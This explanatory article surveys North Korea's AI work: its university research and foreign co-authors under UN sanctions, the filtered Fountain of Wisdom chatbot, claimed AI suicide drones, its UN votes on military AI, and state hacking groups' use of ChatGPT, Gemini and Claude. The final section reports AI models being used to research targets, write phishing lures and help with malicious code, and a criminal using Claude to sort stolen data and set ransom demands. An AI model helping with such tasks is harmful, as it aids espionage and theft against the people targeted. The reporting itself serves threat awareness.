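# North Korea and artificial intelligence: state research, AI-equipped drones and misuse of Western language models

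## State AI research, its foreign co-authors and UN sanctions

North Korea, officially the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (DPRK), is a one-party state of about 26 million people whose scientists have worked on artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1990s. Its universities and ministries run a small research programme. Its leaders say they are putting AI into attack and reconnaissance drones, and its hackers and disguised remote workers use American companies' AI models. The United Nations Security Council first imposed sanctions on the country in 2006 over its nuclear weapons, and it remains under UN sanctions.

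Most North Koreans cannot reach the global internet, which requires the state's permission. They have Kwangmyong instead, a censored national network with no link to the outside (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *North Korea Deploys Its Own AI Chatbot*). Outsiders therefore study North Korean AI through state media, scientific journals and trade exhibitions. State media show what the government wants foreigners or citizens to see. Journal articles are better evidence, but they show what a researcher tried and rarely whether anyone uses the result.

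A technology is dual-use if it has both civilian and military applications, as most AI does. For example, software that picks out a face in a crowd can also pick out a vehicle in a field. A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on large amounts of text. It can write, translate, answer questions and produce code. ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI, runs on such models.

### Who does the research

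Much of what foreigners know about the programme comes from *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research*, a survey Hyuk Kim (2024) compiled from journal articles and state media for the Washington-based research site 38 North. The earliest paper it cites, on a single-layer neural network, dates from 1997. Eunbyul, a program that plays the board game Go, appeared in 1998. Most of the later civilian work addresses practical, local problems. Researchers have used neural networks to forecast air pollution and drought, monitor vibration in hydroelectric turbines, and rank the symptoms of COVID-19.

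State support for AI research grew in the 2010s. In 2013 the government set up an Artificial Intelligence Research Institute under the bureau that guided the information industry, and a new Ministry of Information Industry took over the bureau's work in 2021. Hyuk Kim interprets the promotion to ministry rank as an attempt to end rivalry between agencies, which had held the work back. A 2019 amendment to the constitution added "informatization" to the country's economic aims, and state media declared that year that data was worth more than gold or crude oil.

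Kim Il Sung University, Kim Chaek University of Technology and the National Academy of Sciences do most of the North Korean AI research that foreigners can see. Kim Il Sung University opened a high-technology centre in 2014 for speech and text recognition, simultaneous interpretation and the analysis of large data sets. Many universities have started AI programmes since 2018, and Kim Il Sung University now has a faculty of AI with its own AI Technology Research Institute. South Korea's intelligence service told members of parliament on 29 October 2026 that North Korea had created a body to oversee defence AI (Song 2026, *국정원 "北, 국방 AI 기술 육성 총괄조직 신설"*).

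The university's AI institute follows American work closely. In February 2025 Voice of Korea, a state outlet for foreign audiences, broadcast pictures of the institute's scholars with study material on ChatGPT. One document was titled "GPT-4 Example: Essay Writing", according to The Asia Business Daily's *"DeepSeek Success Is a Defeat for the US," Says North Korea*. The pictures show only that scholars were reading about ChatGPT's functions, which they could do from printed examples without an account. The Korea Times' *N. Korea seen using ChatGPT in AI education* (2025) nevertheless treated the footage as a sign that the university was using the service, and Jung (2025), in *North Korea shows signs of ramping up ChatGPT use*, linked it to worries about cybercrime.

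North Korean companies also advertise AI products. In 2020 the Mangyongdae Information Technology Corporation launched two mobile phones, the Azalea 6 and 7, with what it described as fingerprint, voice, face and text recognition based on deep neural networks. The Yalu River Technology Development Company offers surveillance systems and cameras that use similar methods, and says it has done joint research with firms from more than 20 countries. Hyuk Kim takes both companies' claims from sales flyers in North Korean media, which don't establish that the products work as advertised. The Yalu River flyer gives no error rate for the cameras and doesn't name the foreign firms.

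In late 2025 the Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS), a think tank attached to South Korea's intelligence service, warned that the North was speeding up research on images and speech. MLex's *North Korea's AI research heightens cyber risks, South Korean institute warns* (2025) lists the subjects as face recognition, tracking several objects at once, speech synthesis and accent analysis. The algorithms are light enough to run with little power and little data. According to a Human Rights Foundation newsletter, INSS concluded in a report on the same subjects that the North had "likely achieved functional capabilities". INSS inferred this from recent papers from North Korean universities, and nobody observed the systems at work. The inference is reasonable for face recognition, because working methods have been public for years.

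The preference for light methods fits the country's shortages. In *김정은 시대 북한의 사이버-AI 국가전략*, a Korean-language study of the North's cyber and AI strategy, Yoon (2025) finds a deliberate state effort with structural limits, namely poor hardware, too little energy, and a lack of data caused by the closed national network.

### The Fountain of Wisdom chatbot

In July 2024 South Korean intelligence experts thought North Korea was exploring its own generative AI, according to NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI*. The first one it has shown by name, "AI Service System 1.0, Fountain of Wisdom", was on display at a national information technology exhibition in Pyongyang from 19 to 30 October 2026. Ryongnamsan TV, an educational channel, broadcast a demonstration on 17 November. 38 North analysed the footage, and Reuters reported the findings in a story that Dunya News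 published as *North Korea shows off AI chatbot at IT exhibition* (2026). Kim Il Sung University's AI institute built the system with Phurunhanul Trading Company, a Pyongyang software developer. It answers questions on science and technology in Korean or English, and it translates.

A notice on the screen limits users to questions about science and technology. It continues, in 38 North's translation as quoted by Harrison Dupré: "Do not ask questions with socio-political content or uncultured questions." Users alone are responsible for the consequences of malicious use. A classifier program sorts the questions and passes on to the language model only those it labels as questions of factual knowledge.

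The state calls the project "our style generative AI model" (Morales, 2026, *North Korea shows off 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot*). Analysts doubt that the underlying model is North Korean. 38 North thought it more likely to be an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor its use. It named Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen as examples. INSS reached a similar view in a brief of 26 November 2026, summarised in Park (2026), *INSS "북한 AI '지혜의 샘', 해외모델 개조했을 것"*.

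INSS's stronger argument is about hardware. North Korean papers list the graphics cards used to train their models, and the cards are few and old. A 2022 paper from Kim Il Sung University reports training on four Nvidia Titan XPs, a card from 2017. A 2025 paper from the academy's mathematics institute reports using a single Tesla P100, from 2016. INSS estimates that four such cards would need decades to train a conversational model from scratch.

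A rough calculation supports this. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of text. As an illustration, training a small model of 2 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens would take 6 × (2 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²), or 2.4 × 10²² operations. Four Titan XPs might sustain 2 × 10¹³ operations a second, so they would finish in about 38 years. If somebody instead downloaded the finished model, training it further on 100 million tokens of North Korean text would take about 17 hours on the same hardware.

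In a June 2026 paper, scientists at the State Academy of Sciences described a scaled-down version of GPT-2, an OpenAI design from 2019, which they had trained on Korean text to help a program read handwriting. The only language models that INSS credits North Koreans with training on their own are small helper models like this one. Kim Min-jung of INSS discussed the paper in Radio Free Asia's *North Korea unveils AI chatbot, but puts ideological control before innovation* (2026), noting that it does not prove that its authors downloaded OpenAI's parameters or that North Korea's chatbot is based on foreign technology.

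INSS also cites the filter as evidence that the chatbot is built on a foreign model. Such a model has learned from foreign text, including South Korean web pages, and further training on North Korean material does not erase that knowledge. On this reading, the warning and the classifier are there to keep it from reaching users. The argument is weak, as INSS concedes, because the developers of a wholly domestic model could add the same barriers. Pyongyang would be very unlikely to let users ask any chatbot political questions, whatever its origin.

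The model's identity remains a probable guess. Its makers have not disclosed the hardware or training data, and outsiders do not know how accurate its answers are. The exhibition left the chatbot off its list of ten best products, which INSS takes as a hint that the chatbot is unfinished. INSS expects it to go to schools and universities, probably for science and engineering only. Kim Min-jung also sees a political use, since a permitted chatbot may satisfy curiosity that would otherwise lead people to foreign media.

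### The wargame paper

The clearest military study in the open literature is a short 2022 article by Ri Jong Hyok and Hwang Chol Hyon in *Information Science*, a North Korean journal, on how a software agent should make decisions in a battle game. Ri and Hwang chose reinforcement learning because they considered it faster to run than the alternatives. In this method, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward and gradually shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards.

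In reinforcement learning the reward defines the goal, so it is the part of the paper that reveals most. Hyuk Kim reports three criteria: victory; the number of shells that landed on the enemy divided by the number the agent fired; and the time the agent survived divided by the length of the conflict. If the three are simply added with weights, which is an assumption, the reward is

R = a × V + b × (shells landed ÷ shells fired) + c × (survival time ÷ total time)

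where V is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The figures below are invented.

| | Battle A | Battle B |
|---|---|---|
| Result (V) | won: 1 | lost: 0 |
| Shells landed ÷ fired | 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25 | 8 ÷ 10 = 0.80 |
| Minutes survived ÷ total | 18 ÷ 20 = 0.90 | 12 ÷ 20 = 0.60 |
| R with a = b = c = 1 | 2.15 | 1.40 |
| R with b raised to 5 | 3.15 | 4.60 |

With equal weights, the agent learns to fight as in battle A, where it wastes thirty shells and wins. If the weight on accuracy is raised to five, it learns to fight as in battle B, where it fires seldom, hits often and loses. The survival term has a similar side effect, because an agent that hides for the whole battle gets the full survival reward. The person who sets the weights therefore decides how much ammunition and how many losses a victory justifies.

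To Hyuk Kim, the three terms suggest small engagements with artillery. The paper does not describe the agent or the environment, so it is unclear whether the agent stood for a gun, a tank or a whole unit, or whether the battlefield resembled any real one. Hyuk Kim finds a further clue in the references, which include a Chinese study of air-combat simulation whose lead author works at a military research institution. The clue is modest, because researchers cite what is relevant and available, and the study was on an open international platform. The paper is good evidence that North Korean computer scientists have thought about automated tactics, but no evidence that the army has a working simulator.

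Some civilian papers also raise dual-use questions. In 2022, two Kim Il Sung University scientists, Ho Il Mun and So Chol, and their colleagues published a paper in *Annals of Nuclear Energy* on how to arrange fuel in a power reactor. They used a genetic algorithm, which generates many candidate arrangements, keeps the best, and repeatedly recombines and mutates them. A good arrangement stops individual fuel rods from overheating and raises output. But the two scientists also study burnup, the change in fuel as a reactor consumes it, and spent fuel contains plutonium. Hyuk Kim does not allege a weapons purpose but suggests that their publications are worth watching.

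### Foreign co-authors

38 North's *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research*, also by Hyuk Kim, tries to measure how much of this work involves foreigners. Kim drew up about 800 technical keywords from North Korea's official AI standards and the index of an AI textbook, then used them to search an international database of peer-reviewed literature for papers published from 2017 to 2023 with a North Korean author. The search found 161, which put North Korea 145th among 160 countries, close to Togo and Swaziland. China, in first place, had about 860,000.

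Roughly 70 of the 161 papers had Chinese co-authors, far more than had co-authors from any other foreign country. Forty-five foreign universities and institutes in at least 12 countries published work with a North Korean institution. Several of the most frequent collaborators are in north-east China, close to the North Korean border, including Northeastern University and the Harbin Institute of Technology. Because of links with the Chinese military, some of the Chinese partners are on the Entity List, the United States' register of organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Hyuk Kim found no sign that the joint AI work had direct military applications.

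Not all of the 161 papers are about AI, because some of the keywords, such as principal component analysis, name statistical methods that researchers use in every field. Many of the papers co-written with researchers from countries other than China had little or nothing to do with AI. The database also leaves out North Korea's domestic journals, including *Information Science*, so the total excludes the wargame article published there, the most plainly military item in Hyuk Kim's earlier survey. The ranking measures how visible North Korean research is abroad and is a poor guide to what the country can do.

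In 2017, for example, two North Koreans, Ryongho Jon and Myongguk Jong, published a joint paper with Zhanshan Wang of Northeastern University in China and Chaomin Luo, then at the University of Detroit Mercy in the United States. It dealt with permanent magnet synchronous motors, which are compact, efficient electric motors common in industrial robots. The controller for such a motor normally relies on a sensor that reports the rotor's position. Removing the sensor saves space and money but leaves the controller without a direct reading. The researchers used a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from earlier moments, to keep the motor's speed steady without the sensor.

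They gave robot joints as the intended use. The same motors can also drive machine tools and drones, so the knowledge is dual-use. Jon had taken a doctorate at Northeastern University, where Wang taught. Doctoral training is perhaps a more important channel for such knowledge than a single paper, because it prepares a researcher for a whole career.

The wargame study may also have a foreign link. A Ri Jonghyok of Kim Il Sung University wrote several papers between 2018 and 2020 with Chinese scientists, one of whom was affiliated with the telecommunications company China Unicom. In 2023 the same researcher published on transfer learning, which adapts a trained model to a new task using a small amount of new data. Hyuk Kim points out that a model trained abroad to detect ordinary objects from the air could, in theory, learn to detect military ones this way. However, the link to the wargame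 study rests on a matching name, and the journal gives no details to confirm it.

### What the UN resolutions forbid

Two Security Council resolutions from 2016 bear directly on such work. Resolution 2270, adopted in March, bars states from supplying anything, including technology, that could improve the operational capabilities of North Korea's armed forces. It also restricts specialised teaching of North Koreans in subjects that could serve the nuclear and missile programmes, including advanced computer simulation. Resolution 2321, adopted in November, more broadly requires states to suspend scientific and technical cooperation with people whom North Korea officially sponsors or who represent it, a description that seems to fit a professor at a state university.

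The suspension exempts medical exchanges. In nuclear science, aerospace and advanced manufacturing, the Council's sanctions committee can approve projects case by case. In every other field, a project may go ahead if the government concerned determines that it will not help the nuclear or missile programmes and notifies the committee in advance. AI as such is not on the list of fields that need approval, so the rule that applies depends largely on how a government classifies a project. A neural network that reads Chinese characters falls under the notification rule, but one that controls a robot's motors might count as advanced manufacturing.

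A joint paper is therefore a reason to ask questions, but is not in itself a breach. It may also appear long after the work is over. The motor study's four co-authors had published together in 2016 under largely the same Chinese grants, and Hyuk Kim concludes that the project may have ended before the ban began. This is harder to argue for a June 2019 paper in which a scholar at George Mason University's campus in South Korea and two colleagues at Pyongyang University of Science and Technology improved software for reading printed Chinese. Even then, the paper alone does not show whether a government had cleared the work and notified the committee.

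Sanctions on hardware have a mixed record. Resolution 2397, of December 2017, banned the supply of computer parts, but North Korean researchers have since stated in a paper that they used the Nvidia RTX 2070, which went on sale ten months after the ban, for training. Park reports INSS's conclusion that sanctions aimed mainly at chips need rethinking because export controls do not cover publicly released models. The chatbot supports that conclusion. If the expensive computing is done in California or Hangzhou and the resulting model is free to download, four old cards are enough for the rest. Rented computing is also hard to control through sanctions on chips, so Hyuk Kim wants cloud providers to screen new customers more carefully.

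From 2009 a UN panel of experts was the main public investigator of suspected sanctions violations, reporting its findings to the Security Council. It closed at the end of April 2024, after Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in March. The resolutions remain binding and the sanctions committee still exists. In October 2024 eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up a Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the reporting, but it has no UN mandate, and neither China nor Russia belongs to it. This leaves a gap in the monitoring of AI research, because most of the foreign co-authors come from China.

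Russia may become a second partner. On 19 June 2024, less than two months after the panel closed, Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un signed an agreement in Pyongyang that commits their countries to full-scale cooperation in science and technology. The agreement mentions AI by name, according to NK Insider. Under Resolution 2321, a Russian laboratory could still share models or training data with Kim Il Sung University only if the Russian government, which vetoed the panel's renewal, first judged the project harmless and notified the committee.

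## AI-equipped drones, and North Korea's votes on military AI

North Korea's leaders talk about military AI mostly in connection with drones. Nearly all their claims reach the outside world through the state-run Korean Central News Agency (KCNA), which chooses the photographs and writes the captions. Many of the drones are suicide drones, which destroy a target by crashing into it and exploding. Armies use the term "loitering munition" for a suicide drone that can circle and wait before it attacks.

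### The aircraft and the announcements

North Korea displayed two large drones at a weapons exhibition in Pyongyang in July 2023. 38 North's *Current Status of North Korea's Drone Program* describes both. The Saetbyol-4, a reconnaissance aircraft with a wingspan of about 35 metres, closely resembles the American RQ-4 Global Hawk. The Saetbyol-9 has a wingspan of about 20 metres, resembles the MQ-9 Reaper and carries weapons under its wings. 38 North concludes from serial numbers and parade footage that North Korea has built at least two Saetbyol-4s and probably six or more Saetbyol-9s. State television has shown both models in flight, and the Saetbyol-9 firing a missile.

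North Korea displayed at least six smaller attack drones in November 2024. A burst of gas launches one type from a tube, and a small rocket helps launch others from a rail. North Korea also displayed three quadcopters, which it may have bought abroad. Kim Jong Un ordered the mass production of suicide drones that same month, according to state media.

In March 2025, KCNA reported that Kim had overseen tests of suicide drones equipped with AI, and quoted him as saying that unmanned equipment and AI "should be top-prioritized" in modernising the armed forces, according to *Kim Jong Un oversees tests of AI suicide drones* (Sobhan, 2025). He also inspected upgraded reconnaissance drones that KCNA said could track targets on land and at sea. In the photographs, 38 North found a new optical window under the Saetbyol-4's nose and new side panels, possibly for intercepting electronic signals. Both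 would help the aircraft collect data, but the photographs can't show whether it uses AI, which would be in the software that sorts the data.

On 18 September 2025 Kim watched further tests at Panghyon, the airfield north-west of Pyongyang where the drone programme is based. State media now called the small attack drones the Kumsong series. Kim again named AI as a top priority and wanted more production capacity. At an arms exhibition the next month he promised to make AI and unmanned systems a central part of military modernisation, according to Korea Daily's *Not just nukes*.

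The ruling party's Ninth Congress met from 19 to 23 February 2026 and adopted a five-year plan. KEI's *What the Ninth Party Congress Tells Us* (2026) recounts that Kim reaffirmed the nuclear and missile programmes there and called for stronger conventional forces.

The largest display so far came on 29 October 2026 at the Wonsan-Kalma seaside resort. South Korea's Unification Ministry called it the North's first exhibition devoted entirely to drones, according to ABC News' *North Korea's Kim calls for rapid expansion of drone technology* (2026). Kim demanded "absolute superiority" in drone technology and said that putting high-level AI into unmanned weapons should be a top priority. AsiaOne's *North Korea's Kim urges drone dominance, greater military AI use* (2026) describes racks of small suicide drones, some similar to the American Switchblade 600, and mock targets resembling South Korean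 howitzers and American tanks. One suicide drone struck a mock-up of a South Korean guard post (Cho Chae-won, *무인기·600㎜ 방사포 과시… 北 자폭드론, 韓 모형 GP 때렸다*, 2026).

The exhibition also included a tailless stealth drone that nobody outside the country had seen before. *Highlights From North Korea's Drone-A-Palooza* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) calls it a "very aspirational" concept. In South Korea, *북한 스텔스 무인기까지 공개…자폭드론 수백대, 실전 능력은?* (Park Su-chan, 2026) noted doubts about whether the North's drone technology is ready for real operations.

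### What "AI-equipped" could mean

The phrase could describe at least four quite different machines.

The simplest drones follow a preset route and need no AI. Someone enters a list of coordinates before launch, and the autopilot flies from one to the next. The small North Korean drones that crashed in South Korea in 2014 flew this way, taking pictures with ordinary digital cameras. A suicide drone of this kind can hit a building or a parked vehicle if the coordinates are right.

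In the second kind, a remote operator watches the drone's video and steers it. The operator can follow a moving target, but most of these drones depend on a radio link, which the enemy can jam.

The third method recognises the target's shape during the final approach. A person chooses the target, and the drone gets near it by either of the first two methods. Software then steers it the rest of the way. Typically, a neural network trained on labelled pictures of, say, tanks marks the part of the camera image most likely to contain one, and the autopilot keeps turning the drone to hold that area in the centre. A cruder version, which a government could also advertise as AI, needs no training. The operator marks a patch of the image, and the program looks for the most similar patch in each new frame.

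Recognition software is useful when jamming cuts a drone's link to its operator. Suppose a drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour loses its link 500 metres from a truck moving at 36 kilometres an hour. The truck travels 120 metres in the 12 seconds the drone needs to arrive, so without the software the drone hits an empty road.

Once activated, a drone of the fourth kind searches an area, then selects and attacks targets without further human input, which makes it an autonomous weapon. It may use much the same recognition software as the third kind, but no person has chosen the particular target.

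An outside observer could tell the four apart only by watching the right kind of test:

| Observed result | Preset route | Remote operator | Shape recognition | Own choice of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits a parked vehicle | possible | possible | possible | possible |
| Follows and hits a moving vehicle | no | possible | possible | possible |
| Does so with no link to an operator | no | no | possible | possible |
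| Hits a vehicle that no person had chosen, with no link | no | no | no | possible |

The public evidence on the small drones supports no more than the first row of the table. A still photograph rarely shows whether a vehicle was moving, and it cannot show whether anyone was steering. An investigator would probably need the software itself, perhaps from a captured drone, to tell the last two kinds apart.

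### How well the claims stand up

38 North reviewed the coverage after the September 2025 tests and found that state media had never shown the small drones on video. Even television reports on the tests used stills. Typically, one picture shows a drone close to a target and the next shows a large explosion, with no view of the damage. 38 North could deduce nothing about range or payload. Even for the two large models, the guidance method is unknown, and the optical windows on their noses may have no sensors behind them.

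Korea Daily describes the September material differently, as unblurred "footage" of drones striking mock-ups of American armoured vehicles, which experts took as a sign of confidence in the drones' accuracy. 38 North's description is safer because it distinguishes stills from video, while Korea Daily may be using "footage" loosely. Clear pictures of hits do not establish accuracy without the number of attempts, and KCNA has no reason to publish the misses.

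At least one of the target vehicles was partly made of wood. This weakens any conclusion about the warhead, since wood breaks up more easily than armour. It matters much less for the AI claim, because a plywood tank has the same outline as a steel one to an ordinary camera. A mock-up is therefore a sensible way to test shape recognition.

South Korean observers have nevertheless credited the drones with some autonomy. Yu Yong-weon, a member of the parliamentary defence committee, told Korea Daily that they "likely have rudimentary AI that memorizes and studies target shapes". Hong Min of the Korea Institute for National Unification listed larger warheads, better optical guidance and fully autonomous strikes among the improvements since March 2023, and took them as signs of Russian help. Bruce Bennett of the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, thought it was unclear to what extent people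 or AI had flown the drones in the tests, and that a mixture was quite possible.

Yu's claim is plausible, because software for recognising vehicles is free to download and runs on small computers, and North Korean researchers have published on object tracking. But Yu cited no test in which a drone found a target by its shape, so the claim has no public support beyond its plausibility. Hong's claim has less evidence than Yu's, though it needs more. Photographs can show a bigger warhead or a new lens, but not whether a drone is autonomous. Nothing in the published material shows a North Korean drone choosing its own target. If the Kumsong drones carry any AI, it is most likely shape recognition in the last seconds of flight.

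The October 2026 exhibition did little to change this. South Korea's military detected about ten launches that day, including short-range ballistic missiles, which confirms part of the demonstration. But the accounts of the drone strikes come from KCNA, North Korea's state news agency. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News noted that independent journalists had no access.

### New factories and the war in Ukraine

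Satellite images are a better source on production, since KCNA does not select them. In 2024 Panghyon gained seven hangars, each with a 40-metre opening, wide enough for a Saetbyol-4. Work to rebuild much of a nearby aircraft factory began that July. Its largest new building, apparently a fabrication hall, is 225 metres long and still had no roof in the summer of 2025. 38 North therefore warns against dismissing the programme as a show, and notes that North Korea has a record of improving its weapons step by step.

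An image from 25 February 2026 shows a Saetbyol-4 and a Saetbyol-9 together on the taxiway at Panghyon. In *North Korean UAVs at Panghyon* (2026), the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington judges that both are prototypes or pre-production models, mainly because the airframes and weapons kept changing over two years. It also judges that the aircraft copy the shape of American drones but lack comparable advanced equipment. CSIS suggests that they may instead have been outside that day for an unannounced flight to mark the end of the party congress two days earlier, though they could still be prototypes if so.

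The hangars and the hall are good evidence that North Korea intends to build many drones, but they don't show whether those drones will use AI, because a factory for remotely piloted drones looks the same from above. Bennett doubts how many drones the country can afford and whether it can produce the advanced electronics they need, which sanctions tend to cover. These doubts matter more for AI drones than for simple ones, because every drone that recognises targets needs a camera and a processor, and loses both when it explodes.

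The other argument for taking the programme seriously is based on North Korea's experience in the war in Ukraine. South Korean intelligence estimates that North Korea has sent more than 16,000 personnel to Russia since October 2024. According to South Korea's military, about 4,000 of the first 11,000 were dead or injured by March 2025. 38 North's *Drones and Operational Shift* argues that the survivors adapted by moving from large formations to small ones, improving their camouflage and, when jammers worked poorly, shooting at drones with shotguns. They also probably saw how Russian units use cheap drones to direct artillery fire.

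Most of these are lessons for infantry under attack from drones. The same essay notes that no North Korean aviation, artillery or logistics units, which would have to fit drones into a larger plan, had reportedly fought in the war. But CSIS says North Koreans have operated drones there as well as been targeted by them. It expects the experience to influence later designs, though it says nobody can say how much or when.

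An army that has seen drones jammed has a strong reason to want ones that can finish an attack without a radio link, but that does not mean its engineers can build them. Russian help could shorten the work a great deal, especially if it included software or captured Ukrainian drones. So far, the claim that Russia has helped with AI is inferred from how the weapons look.

### Votes at the United Nations

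While its drone programme grew, North Korea went from abstaining to voting against UN resolutions on autonomous weapons. In December 2023 it abstained on Resolution 78/241, the General Assembly's first on the subject, which asked the Secretary-General for a report and passed by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. On 2 December 2024 it voted with Belarus and Russia against the second, Resolution 79/62, which passed by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions.

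The UN General Assembly's resolution 79/62, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), affirms that international law applies to such weapons and arranges two days of informal consultations in New York in 2025, open to every member state, but it bans nothing. Human Rights Watch (2024), which campaigns for a treaty, says the resolution does not order treaty negotiations because a small number of states, notably the United States, vigorously opposed them. The UN General Assembly's voting record shows that the United States then voted in favour of the resolution and China abstained.

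On 1 December 2025 the Assembly voted on three texts about military AI, and North Korea opposed all of them. The results are in the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*:

| Subject | For | Against | Abstaining | Opponents besides North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, Russia, United States |
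| AI in the military domain | 167 | 5 | 5 | Burundi, Israel, Russia, United States |
| AI in nuclear command and control | 118 | 9 | 44 | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |

These texts were mild too. The first encouraged work towards future negotiations, and the second set up informal exchanges in Geneva. The United States had supported a similar text on military AI in 2024, but now objected that the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

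North Korea's own reasons are harder to establish. Its delegate did not speak when countries explained their positions before the committee vote on military AI on 6 November 2025, according to UN Transcripts' automatic transcript, *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). Russia spoke at length, complaining that the draft promoted an exclusively Western idea of "responsible use", exaggerated the risks and ignored the possibility that AI might reduce errors in combat. Iran, which abstained, said that a few countries must not monopolise such technologies. North Korea may share these views, but its vote alone does not prove that it does.

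Solidarity with Russia explains North Korea's change from abstaining to voting against the resolution in December 2024 better than a wish to avoid limits on AI weapons does. The two countries had signed their partnership agreement that June, and North Korean troops had been in Russia since October. On the day of the vote, North Korea also joined Russia in opposing resolutions on chemical weapons and on weapons of mass destruction in space, as the UN's *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain* records. Kim had ordered mass production of suicide drones only weeks earlier, which fits a wish to avoid limits, but the resolution would not have restricted any drones, even if North Korea had abstained again.

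The vote on nuclear command bears more directly on North Korea's own forces. The text calls for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. A North Korean law that KCNA published in September 2022 provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. The law does not specify that a machine would give the order, and officers could carry out the strike on instructions prepared in advance. France, the United Kingdom and the United States also voted against the text, although they had pledged in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, so a vote against it does not show a wish to automate.

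Negotiations on autonomous weapons have moved slowly, but not because of North Korea. The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where one member can block a proposal. North Korea has not joined the convention, so it cannot block proposals there and would not be bound by rules agreed under it. In November 2026 countries at UN talks agreed to keep talking but made no firm commitment to binding rules. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

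### Absence from the AI summits

North Korea has a seat at the UN as a member state, but host governments choose who attends AI summits. It has not taken part in the summit series that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and reached India in February 2026. The signatories of the Bletchley declaration on AI safety were the European Union and 28 countries, including China but not North Korea.

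A separate series of summits deals with responsible military AI. The Dutch hosts of the first, in February 2023, did not invite Russia, which still calls the format non-inclusive. It is unclear whether the hosts of either series ever invited North Korea, so its absence is weak evidence that it refuses to discuss AI. Both series met in Seoul in 2024, the year Kim declared South Korea to be North Korea's principal enemy, and his government would hardly have sent a delegation even if invited.

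## How state hacking groups use Western language models

There is better evidence of AI use by North Korea's hackers than of AI use in its drones, because the hackers have to work on other people's computers. Their victims can examine the malicious software, and the American companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can read what users of suspicious accounts typed. The companies have published some of their findings since February 2024.

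### The groups and their aims

Kimsuky, which Microsoft calls Emerald Sleet, spies on governments, academics and specialists on Korea. Lazarus is a looser label for a family of groups. Some of them steal military secrets, and others steal cryptocurrency, which can be sent abroad without a bank. Each security company names groups based on its own data, so one group may have several names, and the groups behind two names may only partly overlap.

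| Group | Other names or links | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Kimsuky | Emerald Sleet, Velvet Chollima | political and military intelligence |
| UNC2970 | linked to Lazarus | defence secrets |
| APT45 | Andariel | military technology, ransom payments |
| TraderTraitor | part of Lazarus, according to Japan's Financial Services Agency | cryptocurrency |
| UNC1069 | MASAN, MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE | cryptocurrency |
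| Famous Chollima | UNC5342; runs the "Contagious Interview" campaign | cryptocurrency, stolen through software developers |

North Korean hackers stole a record $2 billion in digital assets in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), including $1.46 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit.

### Stages of an operation

An operation usually starts with research on the target. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI reported that Emerald Sleet had used OpenAI's models to find experts and organisations working on defence in the Asia-Pacific region. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that UNC2970, whose members pose as corporate recruiters, used Gemini in late 2025 to look up defence and cybersecurity companies, technical job roles and salaries. A model speeds up this research by condensing public profiles and company pages into a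 summary from which a hacker can invent a believable job offer. Google acknowledges that such questions resemble routine professional research, so they are suspicious mainly when the company already knows who is asking.

The hackers then need a lure, typically a phishing message that tricks its reader into opening a file or giving up a password. Many lures used to be easy to spot because of their clumsy language. North Koreans have this problem even in Korean, because vocabulary differs between North and South. South Korean police have treated North Korean words in phishing emails as a clue to their origin. Language models remove much of this difficulty. In November 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that UNC1069 had used Gemini to write Spanish-language work excuses and requests to reschedule meetings. Image generators help too. Genians, a South Korean security company, found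 in 2025 that Kimsuky had sent emails with a fake South Korean military identity card, and concluded from the image file that an AI tool had produced it.

State hackers also use language models for coding, which Google calls one of their most consistent uses of Gemini. Emerald Sleet sought help with simple scripts in 2024, and later accounts sought help finding errors in longer programs. A model saves these hackers hours of searching, as it does for other programmers. *Inside Lazarus* (Hutchins, 2026) describes a group that uses AI to attack blockchain software developers on a large scale. The security company Expel believes with high confidence that the group is North Korean and state-sponsored.

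Traces of AI in code are harder to interpret. SC Media's *Illicit AI-assisted commit-linked npm dependency compromises crypto wallets* links a malicious software component from Famous Chollima to a code change that listed Claude, Anthropic's model, as co-author. The label indicates that Claude helped with the change but does not identify who was using it. That person could have been a developer whom the hackers had tricked into adding the component.

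The evidence is thinnest for the last stage, handling stolen data. Google's November 2025 report lists data theft among the uses of Gemini by state hackers from North Korea, Iran and China, but its summary groups the three countries together. A model could translate stolen documents and pick out the valuable ones. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal with no reported link to North Korea who used Claude to sort stolen financial and medical records and decide how much ransom to demand.

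### What the companies have reported since 2024

The February 2024 disclosure covered five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and OpenAI closed their accounts. Emerald Sleet had also asked OpenAI's models about publicly known software flaws and used them to draft text suitable for phishing. OpenAI judged that its models offered attackers little beyond what existing tools did, and Microsoft had not seen a significant attack that relied on them. Both findings applied to the models of the time, which were much weaker than those of 2026.

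In January 2025, Google concluded that hackers using Gemini were working faster but had not gained new abilities, according to Fortune (2025). The hackers were linked to North Korea, China, Iran, Russia and more than a dozen other countries. North Korean users asked about cryptocurrency and the South Korean military, among other subjects, and some sought help applying for remote jobs.

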